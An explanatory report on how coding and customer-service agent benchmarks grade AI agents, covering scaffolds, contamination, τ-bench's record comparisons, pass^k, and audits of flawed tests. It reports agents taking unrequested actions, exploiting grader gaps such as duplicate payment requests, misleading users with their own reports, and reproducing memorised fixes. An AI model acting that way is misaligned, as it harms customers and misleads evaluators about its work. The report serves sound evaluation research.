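A model needs a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that lets it read files, run commands and make edits. In 2024, GPT-4's score on a 300-task selection from SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold, so a score measures the model and scaffold together.

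Differences in scaffold can reverse a ranking. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran every model in the same scaffold, which offered only a command line. GPT-5.4 resolved 50.5% of the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 56.7%. The developers' own figures had put GPT-5.4 ahead, at 57.7% against 53.4%. When the Center ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, its score rose to 54.7%. A common scaffold allows a more controlled comparison of models, but the Codex score may be more useful to a company that will use GPT-5.4 through Codex.

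Evaluators also have to keep the solution out of the agent's reach. A repository's history can include the later change that fixed the bug, and the project's public page usually contains it too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup that deletes all history after the issue and cuts off network access. The Center for AI Safety also hides the history and blocks GitHub. Epoch AI tells the model not to alter the tests, because an agent that renamed a function and updated the visible tests to match would still fail the hidden ones. It uses 484 of the 500 tasks, because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers.

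### Scores in late 2026

Verified no longer separates the best models well. A table in R&D World (2026), drawn largely from Anthropic's published test results, lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. OpenAI has stopped reporting Verified scores, partly because models that saw the tasks in training were more likely to pass. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended Pro as an interim replacement, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since publicised scores on other tests as well.

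One of these is DeepSWE, from the startup Datacurve. According to Epoch AI, people wrote its 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects in five languages. Nobody submitted the solutions to those projects, so a model can't have memorised a merged fix. A handwritten program grades each task by checking how the software behaves. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the solutions are about 5.5 times as long as SWE-bench Pro's, although the instructions are shorter. DeepSWE is better protected against contamination than SWE-bench, but its tasks don't come from real users' reports.

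DeepSWE initially separated models that had scored close together on Pro. GPT-5.5 led with 70%, 16 points ahead of its nearest competitor, according to VentureBeat. In September, InfoQ (2026) reported OpenAI's figure of 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra on version 1.1 of DeepSWE. Anthropic's September results for Claude Fable 5.1, which Vellum reproduces, instead include CursorBench, another test of coding agents, so the two companies' headline figures are not comparable.

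Snorkel AI (2026) runs Senior SWE-Bench, which includes tasks that require an agent to investigate a problem before fixing it. It publishes one score for passing tests of the software's behaviour and another that also reflects code quality. The difference matters because METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing SWE-bench Verified patches from agents of 2024 and 2025.

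| Test | Model | Score | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Senior SWE-Bench, behaviour only | Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | Snorkel AI, July 2026 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| CursorBench 3.2.0 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 73.4% | Anthropic, September 2026 |

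Independent evaluators combine several tests to compare models more broadly. The testing company Artificial Analysis has replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored Fable 5.1 at 70 and GPT-6 Astra at 67, each in its developer's own scaffold. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Fable 5.1 also led on a separate software engineering index from Epoch AI, by 167 to 164.

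Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matched GPT-6 Astra on the coding index in November, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below its predecessor. Sol's score fell mainly because it left out key facts more often on a question-answering test. A change in this index therefore does not necessarily reflect a change in the ability to fix bugs.

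### Private company code

Scores on private code are generally lower. When Deng and colleagues first ran Pro, GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of the commercial ones. According to Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the commercial set in autumn 2026 with 51.5%, compared with its 61.5% on the public set. Models' familiarity with the public projects could explain part of the gap, but the startups' code may also be harder to work with. Because the two sets contain different projects, comparing their scores can't separate these explanations.

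Real-SWE consists entirely of private code. Specific Labs, the company behind it, licensed the repositories from other businesses and ran the models itself. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results from September for eight combinations of model and scaffold, each of which attempted ten tasks eight times:

| Model | Scaffold | Attempts resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% |
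| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 16.2% |

In one task, a billing service has stopped adding tax to invoices. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax service's rate for the buyer's address, and some charge no tax. Exempt customers must never be charged tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code must report the problem and still issue the invoice. Once a customer has paid, the code must file the sale with the tax service. The agent therefore has to work with copies of the outside services as well as the company's code.

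Real-SWE's instructions are deliberately less complete than Pro's, so agents have to discover some details from the code and surrounding tools. Lower scores on Real-SWE may therefore reflect vaguer instructions and more complicated systems as well as unfamiliar code. Because the code is private, outsiders can't easily check whether the tests are fair.

Ten tasks are too few for a precise ranking. Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra is four attempts out of 80, and repeating each task eight times gives little evidence of how a model would do on other tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about twice as many attempts as GPT-5.6 Sol, although Artificial Analysis put them only two points apart on its coding index. Private code may expose a difference that public tests miss, or the ten tasks may happen to suit the newer model.

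## Refunds, orders and bookings, graded by the final records

An AI agent that serves customers changes a company's records, for example by entering a refund, an exchange or a new booking. In June 2024, Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, launched τ-bench, which grades agents by those records. It had 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

### Mei Davis's return

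In one of the shop tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent cannot directly read the shop's database of customers, products and orders, so it has to use tools to look up information and change orders. It also has to follow a written policy, which requires it to identify the customer, for example by name and postcode, and to get an explicit "yes" before it changes anything.

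A language model plays Mei. Its private instructions describe who she is, what she wants and how she behaves. She is in debt and sad, and she keeps her messages very brief. The agent learns all this only by talking to her.

All three items belong to one delivered order. A return or an exchange changes the order's status, so the agent can do only one. Under her instructions, Mei wants whichever saves her more money in that case, and she wants to hear both amounts. Returning the bottle would give her $54.04, while the exchange would save her $41.64. A correct agent tells her both figures, gets her consent and returns the bottle.

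When the conversation ends, a program calculates the reward:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one and 0 otherwise. The grader produces the correct database by carrying out the reference actions, here a single return, on a fresh copy. The second factor, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information, here "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that returns the bottle without mentioning $41.64 scores 1 × 0 = 0.

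The agent's wording and the order of its lookups do not affect the grade. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, compared agents' runs with the reference solutions. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each additional difference in the number of record-changing calls cut the odds of success by 96%, while each additional difference in the number of lookups cut them by 19%. Much of this gap follows from the grading, because a lookup cannot alter a record, so an agent can make unnecessary lookups and still pass.

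τ-bench's designers warn that r = 1 is a necessary condition for success but not a sufficient one. If an agent returned the bottle without asking Mei, it would break the policy and take the decision away from her, yet the database would look the same. Neither factor checks for consent.

Many published scores don't use the whole formula either. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) note in *A Matter of TASTE* that, for most tasks, the main reward now excludes checks on what the agent told the customer, so an agent can pass without giving Mei either figure.

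### One correct database

This kind of grading needs a single correct database, so the designers wrote each task to have only one acceptable result. Without Mei's preference for the larger saving, a return and an exchange would both be reasonable. The designers also avoided free text in the records. The shop accepts only two reasons for cancelling an order, for example, because two agents writing their own explanations would leave different databases.

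This rules out much of ordinary customer service. Real customers may be happy with any of several flights, or may not know what they want until they hear the options. An employee may apologize with a voucher when the policy doesn't fix the amount. Storing several acceptable databases, as Zhu and colleagues advise, helps only with results that the designers foresee. Comparing records also doesn't measure how well an agent calms an angry customer or explains a bill.

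Even simple requests are hard to write without ambiguity. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every τ-bench task and judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions lacked necessary detail. In one task, the customer asked to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and the grader accepted only one.

Some of the stored answers were simply wrong. One required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. Another required a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allowed one only after the customer had changed or cancelled the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. An agent that followed the policy would fail both tasks, so r = 1 was not always necessary for success. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such faults limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the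 shop tasks. They corrected the answers, added detail to the instructions and released the result as τ-bench Verified:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first of the three on the airline tasks, so the faults had distorted the ranking as well as lowered the scores. Some of the improvement may come from the clearer instructions, which can make a task both fairer and easier.

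Another remedy is to discard the faulty tasks. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and directs readers to a version with the other 26.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A shop needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time, so τ-bench introduced pass^k (success in all k attempts) as a stricter alternative to the older pass@k (success in at least one).

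Suppose evaluators run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. They can estimate both measures by imagining that they pick k of the n trials at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. There are C(n, k) possible groups of trials. Of these, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

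pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Evaluators calculate this for each task and then average over the tasks. For an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials, the results are:

| k | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/8 = 75% | 1 − 2/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 15/28 = 54% | 1 − 1/28 = 96% |
| 4 | 15/70 = 21% | 1 − 0/70 = 100% |

Counting groups gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that k trials all succeed. If the agent succeeds with probability p in each independent trial, every group of k trials has a probability pᵏ of containing only successes, so the expected share of such groups is also pᵏ. Raising the measured success rate to the power k would be simpler, giving 0.75⁴, or 32%, for k = 4, but it overstates the result on average because 75% is only an estimate from eight trials.

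Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one agent succeeds half the time on every task, while another always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both average 50%, but the first agent's pass^8, the chance that it succeeds on all eight attempts at a task, is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, while the second's is 50%. A company could find out which requests the second agent handles and give it only those. The first agent could fail on any request, so somebody has to check each result.

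For the same reason, nobody can calculate pass^k from an average alone. In *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, on Salesforce's engineering blog, Banerjee writes that for an agent that succeeds 9 times out of 10, pass^10 drops to about one in three. That is right if the agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. If it always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, its pass^10 is 90%.

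Consistency is also of little use if an agent usually fails. Of the 13 agents that Princeton HAL tested on the original airline tasks, the least accurate, at 21.3%, had the most consistent outcomes, presumably because it failed the same tasks each time.

Pass@k is a poor measure for agents that change records. A programmer can throw away two bad functions and keep the third, but a customer whose agent makes two wrong bookings before the right one is left with all three. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduces UI-TAU Bench, which applies τ-bench's methods to ten databases built from public data. Claude Opus 5 produced exactly the right database in at least one of three sessions on 46.67% of a set of 300 tasks. That figure shows what the model can sometimes do, but it counts a task as a success even if the other two sessions left wrong records that a customer would have to deal with.

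### Scores since 2024

In the first τ-bench results, from 2024, GPT-4o did best, completing 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. These figures include the faulty tasks.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers also have tools. If a phone's settings are wrong, the agent cannot change them and has to talk the customer through fixing them. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled everything themselves. A benchmark in which only the agent can act would not reveal this weakness.

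In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added banking and spoken conversations and incorporated many corrections from outside audits, including the Amazon one. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), the public release by then had more than 75 fixes to the airline and shop tasks. The best models routinely complete over 80% of the airline, shop and telecom tasks, according to Sierra's May update, *τ-knowledge*.

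The banking tasks are harder. The agent has to search 698 documents for the relevant rules, and a task needs information from 18.6 of them on average. A customer might dispute a payment and also ask for a higher credit limit, and the rules for one request can affect the other. At launch, GPT-5.2 led with a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. Models reached only about 40% even when the researchers gave them the right documents, so searching was not the only difficulty. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* has since ranked Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, narrowly ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

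If GPT-5.5 had had the same 37.4% chance of success on every banking task, its pass^4 would have been 0.374⁴, or about 2%. Its actual pass^4 was 20.6%, which means that it succeeded reliably on some tasks and rarely on others, more like an agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks than one with a 50% chance on each.

Errors in the benchmark cause some of the remaining failures. *SENTINEL* (2026) compared 2,572 failed banking runs with the stored answers and found tasks that no correct agent could pass, because the stored answer contradicted the policy or depended on something that the policy and the customer's instructions left open. Newer benchmarks have the same problem. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on emotional customers, people reviewed all 580 tasks before release and found that 101 needed correction.

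Keren and colleagues argue that scores on the older tasks are high partly because the tasks are so similar. They generated new tasks for the airline, shop and telecom company by starting from varied sequences of tool calls and writing a request to fit each one. They then made the customers less cooperative and added misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 82% to 56% on airline tasks and from 94% to 61% on telecom tasks. The drop alone doesn't discredit the older results, because a deliberately harder test will always give lower scores. Their argument is better supported by the variety of the new tasks, which require more than twice as many different combinations of tools as the older ones.

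Grading by the final records also allows comparisons between quite different systems. Sierra gave voice agents spoken versions of the tasks and graded them in the same way. It reports that the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. A common failure is mishearing one letter of a name or email address at the start of a call, which leaves the agent unable to identify the customer.

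### Changes nobody asked for

Sierra found that many models completed the expected banking actions but also took unrequested ones, such as opening a fraud dispute while ordering a replacement card. τ-bench's exact comparison detects these extra actions because any additional record makes the database differ from the correct one.

In AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. Its tests check which database tables changed and whether the new records have the required properties. The tests can accept more than one correct result, but they catch an unwanted change only if a test covers it.

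*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) looked for gaps in AppWorld's tests by planting errors in correct runs. The tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work, but they sometimes missed the error when Abrich repeated the last change in a run. In one task, the agent has to send payment requests to three coworkers who haven't paid for a work dinner. If it sends one of them a second request, it still passes, because the tests match requests to people without counting the requests. Two groups of three tasks had this gap, and the duplicate passed in all six.

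A test that counted the new records rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct runs. It also accepted all 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed, although in one of them the agent had started playing music when the task was only to queue songs. Abrich chose the errors after reading the tests, so the results don't show how often agents exploit such gaps. But in AppWorld's baseline results, 29 failed runs made the same payment request twice.

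Abrich found another gap in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow. A script in the web page records when an agent fills in a field that the task didn't mention, but submitting the form loads a new page, which erases that record. When the grader checked only after submission, it passed all 36 runs with an extra field filled in. Developers also use these graders to reward agents in training. An agent that sends a duplicate request gets the same reward as one that doesn't, so training doesn't discourage duplicates.

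CRMAgentBench, Salesforce's benchmark of customer management tasks, also checks how the agent reached the result. Banerjee says an agent succeeds only if it used the right tools in the right order with the right inputs, left the right final records, changed nothing else and avoided every forbidden action. In one task, the agent must calculate the return on a marketing campaign without being told the campaign's ID. The grader checks that the agent looked up the ID before using it, so an agent that guesses the ID correctly still fails. The best model in Banerjee's results scored 96% on the easy tasks and 66% on the hard ones.

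These checks can catch behavior that τ-bench misses, such as an agent looking up data it has no permission to see but still leaving the final records correct. They also have the same main weakness as comparing tool calls, so requiring steps in a set order is easiest to justify when the company has a reason for it, such as checking identity before disclosing an account balance.

In some tasks, the agent should change nothing. *Veritas* (2026) counts 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass them. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It has 96 shop tasks in which the agent should recognise an obstacle and leave the records alone, and it pairs each with a version that the agent can complete, so an agent that refuses everything fails all the completable versions.

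### Websites whose records are out of reach

All these benchmarks use simulated companies or test systems whose records the evaluators can read. On a live website, only the company that runs it can read its records. Online-Mind2Web, released in 2025, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, so a person or a language model has to judge each attempt from screenshots and the agent's actions.

The benchmark's model judge, WebJudge, first lists the task's requirements, such as a price limit or a date. It then picks the screenshots that show relevant progress, because a long run can produce more images than a model handles well. Finally, it uses the requirements, the agent's actions and the chosen screenshots to decide whether the agent succeeded. Its verdicts matched those of human judges about 85% of the time, which is accurate enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one but not to rank two agents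 a few points apart.

In the first human-judged results, OpenAI's Operator scored highest, at 61%. An agent called Browser Use scored about 30%, though its developers had reported 89% on an earlier benchmark of live websites. The earlier benchmark had easier tasks and a different judge, so the gap is not due to the judge's errors alone.

Screenshots can also mislead. A confirmation page suggests that an order exists, but the evaluator cannot check the seller's records. Screenshots are still better evidence than the agent's own report, which misled many of the simulated users in Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment.

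Fixed rules may not be a better substitute. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lù and colleagues in which rule-based checks recognised only 55.9% of the web agent runs that experts considered successful. The rules required exact matches, so they rejected runs over differences that didn't matter.

### Simulated and real customers

Final records depend on the customer as well as the agent. If the model playing Mei leaves out the request for both amounts, or accepts an exchange she doesn't want, the agent may fail without making a mistake. The agent's job can also be easier than it would be with most people, if the model lists all the facts in its first message.

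Studies with real people have found both kinds of distortion. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' experiment, the simulated customers were more cooperative than the people who played the same role, expressed themselves more uniformly and showed less frustration, so agents succeeded more often with them. *Lost in Simulation*, which also compared real and simulated customers on τ-bench's shop tasks, found that simulations overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. The simulated customers were also a worse substitute for some groups, including speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

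The choice of model to play the customer can matter as much as the choice of agent. *Lost in Simulation* found differences of up to 9 percentage points, and Keren and colleagues found much larger ones on the corrected tasks:

| Agent | Tasks | Gemini 3 Flash as customer | GPT-5.2 as customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Shop | 92% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Shop | 88% | 87% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | Shop | 47% | 67% |
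| DeepSeek 3.1 | Telecom | 53% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 beats Gemini 3 Flash on the shop tasks with one simulated customer but loses by 18 points with the other. DeepSeek does better with the customer that lowers GPT-5.2's score, so neither customer is consistently easier. A τ-bench score therefore means little without knowing which model played the customer, and scores are only comparable when that model is the same.

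A simulation can be more faithful if it limits what the simulated person can do. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the customer can report only what the simulated phone shows, so the model playing the customer is less able to invent facts. A simulation can also copy the behaviour of real people. Wu and colleagues analysed 20,859 sessions in which developers used a company's coding assistant. They recorded whether each developer described the problem clearly, whether they suggested a cause, and whether that cause was right. They then had simulated developers change their manner from turn to turn in the same proportions as the real developers. Every agent attempting a given task met the same sequence of moods and hints.

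The length of the conversation changed the ranking in this test. Claude Fable 5.1 fixed the most bugs after one message (31.9%), while GPT-6 Astra had fixed the most by the eighth turn (81.9%). Copying how developers talk makes the test more realistic, but only a trial with real developers could show whether they would get the same results.

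## Audits of bug-fixing tests: correct fixes rejected and wrong fixes accepted

Programmers wrote SWE-bench's hidden tests to check one particular fix for each bug, so the tests can reject a different fix that is correct or accept one that is wrong.

Let p be the share of tasks that an agent really solves. Let f be the share of its correct fixes that the tests reject (the false-fail rate), and g the share of its wrong fixes that they accept (the false-pass rate). Then

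observed pass rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fixes | 60 | 50 |
| Correct fixes that the tests reject | 12 (f = 20%) | 2 (f = 4%) |
| Wrong fixes | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong fixes that the tests accept | 4 (g = 10%) | 10 (g = 20%) |
| Observed passes | 52 | 58 |

On average the agents solve 55 tasks and pass 55, so the errors cancel out. But B scores six points higher than A even though it solves ten fewer tasks.

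The ranking reverses because f and g differ between the agents. If both had A's error rates, each agent's observed score would be g + p(1 − f − g), or 0.1 + 0.7p. The better agent would still score higher, but a true gap of ten points would shrink to seven. An evaluator who knew the rates could recover the true figure from p = (observed − g)/(1 − f − g). For A, that gives (0.52 − 0.10)/0.70, or 60%.

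Nobody knows the rates exactly, and they probably differ between agents. For example, a model that saw the original fix in training is more likely to choose the function name that the tests expect, which lowers its f without making it better at programming.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any fault they reported.

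The engineers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests were too narrow because they required a detail of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. In 26, the tests were too wide because they checked for functions that the description never mentioned. The remaining seven had other faults.

One of the narrow tests concerns pylint, a Python code checker that comes with a program for drawing diagrams of a project's classes. A user filed an issue asking for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code on what kind of value a variable should hold. The original fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name even though the issue doesn't mention it. An agent could add type hints to the diagrams correctly and still fail with an import error before any test in the file had run.

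One example of a wide test involves `nthroot_mod`, a function in the algebra library SymPy that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The issue description said that the function sometimes missed the solution zero. The original pull request fixed this and two other reported problems, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two, which were not in the description.

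The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It picked tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are likely to be concentrated there, so the figure can't be used as an error rate for the whole benchmark. Even if the 362 unaudited tasks are all sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16% of the full 500. The selection also made the audit much better at finding tests that reject correct fixes than tests that accept wrong ones. If a task's tests accepted almost anything, o3 would have passed it every time, and OpenAI would not have reviewed it.

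If no agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% in June 2026. If this score covers all 500 tasks, the model passed at least 59 of the faulty ones. Some of the faults may make a task very hard rather than impossible, but better programming probably does not explain all 59 passes.

### Fixes that models remember

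GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. This information came from the release notes for a version that did not exist when the issue was written.

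OpenAI looked for such memories in other models by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had access to each task's description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to try different approaches. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained. When a reply seemed to show strong contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

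All three models could reproduce at least some gold patches or descriptions. Given only the ID of a task about validating usernames, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method edited in a change to the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

GPT-5.2's example is django-11451, the login bug that Augustin reported. Given part of the issue's title, the model produced the two lines that Django added, including a check for a missing password that the title doesn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the lines above the step that reads the site's own login field, which breaks email logins. So remembering a fix evidently doesn't guarantee a pass, although an agent that could run the code would probably notice the mistake.

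These probes show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. GPT-5 was pushing the models to remember, whereas an agent fixing a bug may never use that memory. OpenAI does report evidence that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, because they knew details missing from the description.

More recent benchmarks have the same problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a model that listed all four vocal ranges used in a task's hidden tests, although the task's instructions mentioned none of them. The paper also found that base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, could reproduce complete benchmark questions with their reference answers.

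Even DeepSWE scores may be inflated by training on its tasks. The tasks were written from scratch, and nobody had published their solutions in the original projects, but developers could still train on them afterwards. Models' scores dropped sharply on MaxxBench, a benchmark that makes slight changes to the requirements or starting code of DeepSWE tasks. The altered tasks may be somewhat harder, but a model that had learned the general skill should cope with slight changes.

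### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI advised other developers to report SWE-bench Pro instead of Verified. Its probes had found contamination in Pro too, but less often, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch. OpenAI withdrew this advice in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

This audit began with the whole public set instead of the tasks that one model failed. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways:

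- AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which sometimes settles a question that the description leaves open. A researcher made the final decision, and this review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%).
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they looked at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%).

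Both reviews found tests that were too strict, tests that checked too little, and task descriptions that omitted requirements or misled the agent. They differed most over tests that checked too little, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all public tasks and the reviewing agents in only 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed faults there.

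By then the best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Only 72.6% of the tasks were left after excluding the 27.4% flagged as broken, so the agent with the best score must have passed at least 56 flagged tasks, or 7.7% of the total. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105, or 14.4%.

Thin tests can let an incomplete fix through, which explains some of these passes but not all. In their review, the agents named thin tests as the main fault in about 30 tasks. Even if the model passed every one of those, it also passed at least 26 tasks with a different main fault, or at least 36 by the engineers' figures.

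To pass such a task, a model has to meet a requirement that its instructions omit or misstate. It can sometimes guess the requirement, for example by naming a function according to the project's conventions. It may also have memorized the original fix, or find it online if the evaluator hasn't blocked network access. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

### Repairing the benchmark

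Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, tried to repair the public tasks instead of abandoning them. They combined automated audits with 404 hours of work by 23 engineers. By the end they had changed 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642:

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Requirement missing from the instructions | 119 | 22 |
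| Solution given away in the instructions | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

These figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because many of the repairs were minor. The largest group of repairs mostly changed the grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of a whole project's. Some faults of this kind did cause agents to lose passes. In 44 runs, an agent had edited a sample data file that the hidden tests also needed to change. The grading program could not apply the tests to the agent's version, so it failed the run whether or not the fix worked.

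The requirements missing from the instructions were usually small details. In one task, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions said to use the name of an application's folder if the application's name was unreadable, so agents reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample" because the original fix removed the ".app" ending. The researchers added this requirement to the instructions.

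They edited the instructions rather than altering tests to suit them, because altering the tests would change what the benchmark measures. To check an edit, they had an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution write the code from the new text alone. If that code failed the hidden tests, they did not release the edit.

Every agent setup had previously failed 18 of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, and all the leading systems now solve 15. This is good evidence that missing details in the instructions, rather than difficult programming, caused many of the failures. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the whole repaired set, though it may have remembered some of the fixes, since all the solutions were public before these models existed.

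### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Hidden tests can fairly include cases the agent could not predict. *Relic* (2026) allows evaluators to hide test cases but not requirements. If the instructions ask for a program that reads any valid JSON file, evaluators can fairly test it on a valid JSON file the agent has never seen. If the instructions mention only JSON and CSV files, a test with a YAML file is unfair because it adds a requirement.

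Names often cause trouble, as in the pylint task. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork*, a study from October 2026, measured the effect on 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks where the tests and the original fix share a new name. GPT 5.6 Luna solved 55.9% of them when given only the problem description. When the researchers also gave it each shared item's name, type, location and inputs, it solved 73.5%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a weaker model, improved from 10.3% to 29.4%.

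Full hints raised DeepSeek's score further, to 72.1% of the 68 tasks, but they did so by giving away answers. In one task, the agent must write a function that finds a suitable language setting on a computer. The short hint gives the function's name, its file and its inputs. The full hint is thirteen times as long and also names the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to report. Another model had written the full hints from the gold patches, and an AI judge found that they disclosed much of the solution. Each model made only one attempt per task, so small differences are unreliable, but the rise from 29.4% to 72.1% is large.

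The requirements that Deng and colleagues added to Pro's official instructions carry the same risk, so giving the agent more information isn't enough to make a benchmark fair.

Vague instructions don't always produce false fails, because the tests may not check the vague part. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks left out a requirement that the reference solution met and most passing agents did not. One task concerns a text window that should scroll to show new text only if it is "already following the end", which the instructions don't define. The official tests check the window's initial state only with automatic scrolling on, where both possible readings give the same result, so every audited attempt passed. A stricter test based on the reference solution would have turned all of these reasonable attempts into false fails.

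### Wrong fixes that pass

In other cases, the tests miss a clear error. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a Django task about queries that group records, for example to count each customer's orders. Django was adding the fields from a model's default sort order to the grouping, which can split one group into several. A patch can remove those fields, as it should, but cause a new fault in queries that specify their own sort order. The patch still passes because the tests use only the default order.

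Dan and colleagues found even less thorough tests in a task that asks for a cache, which saves results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. The tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that saves nothing and never finds anything would pass.

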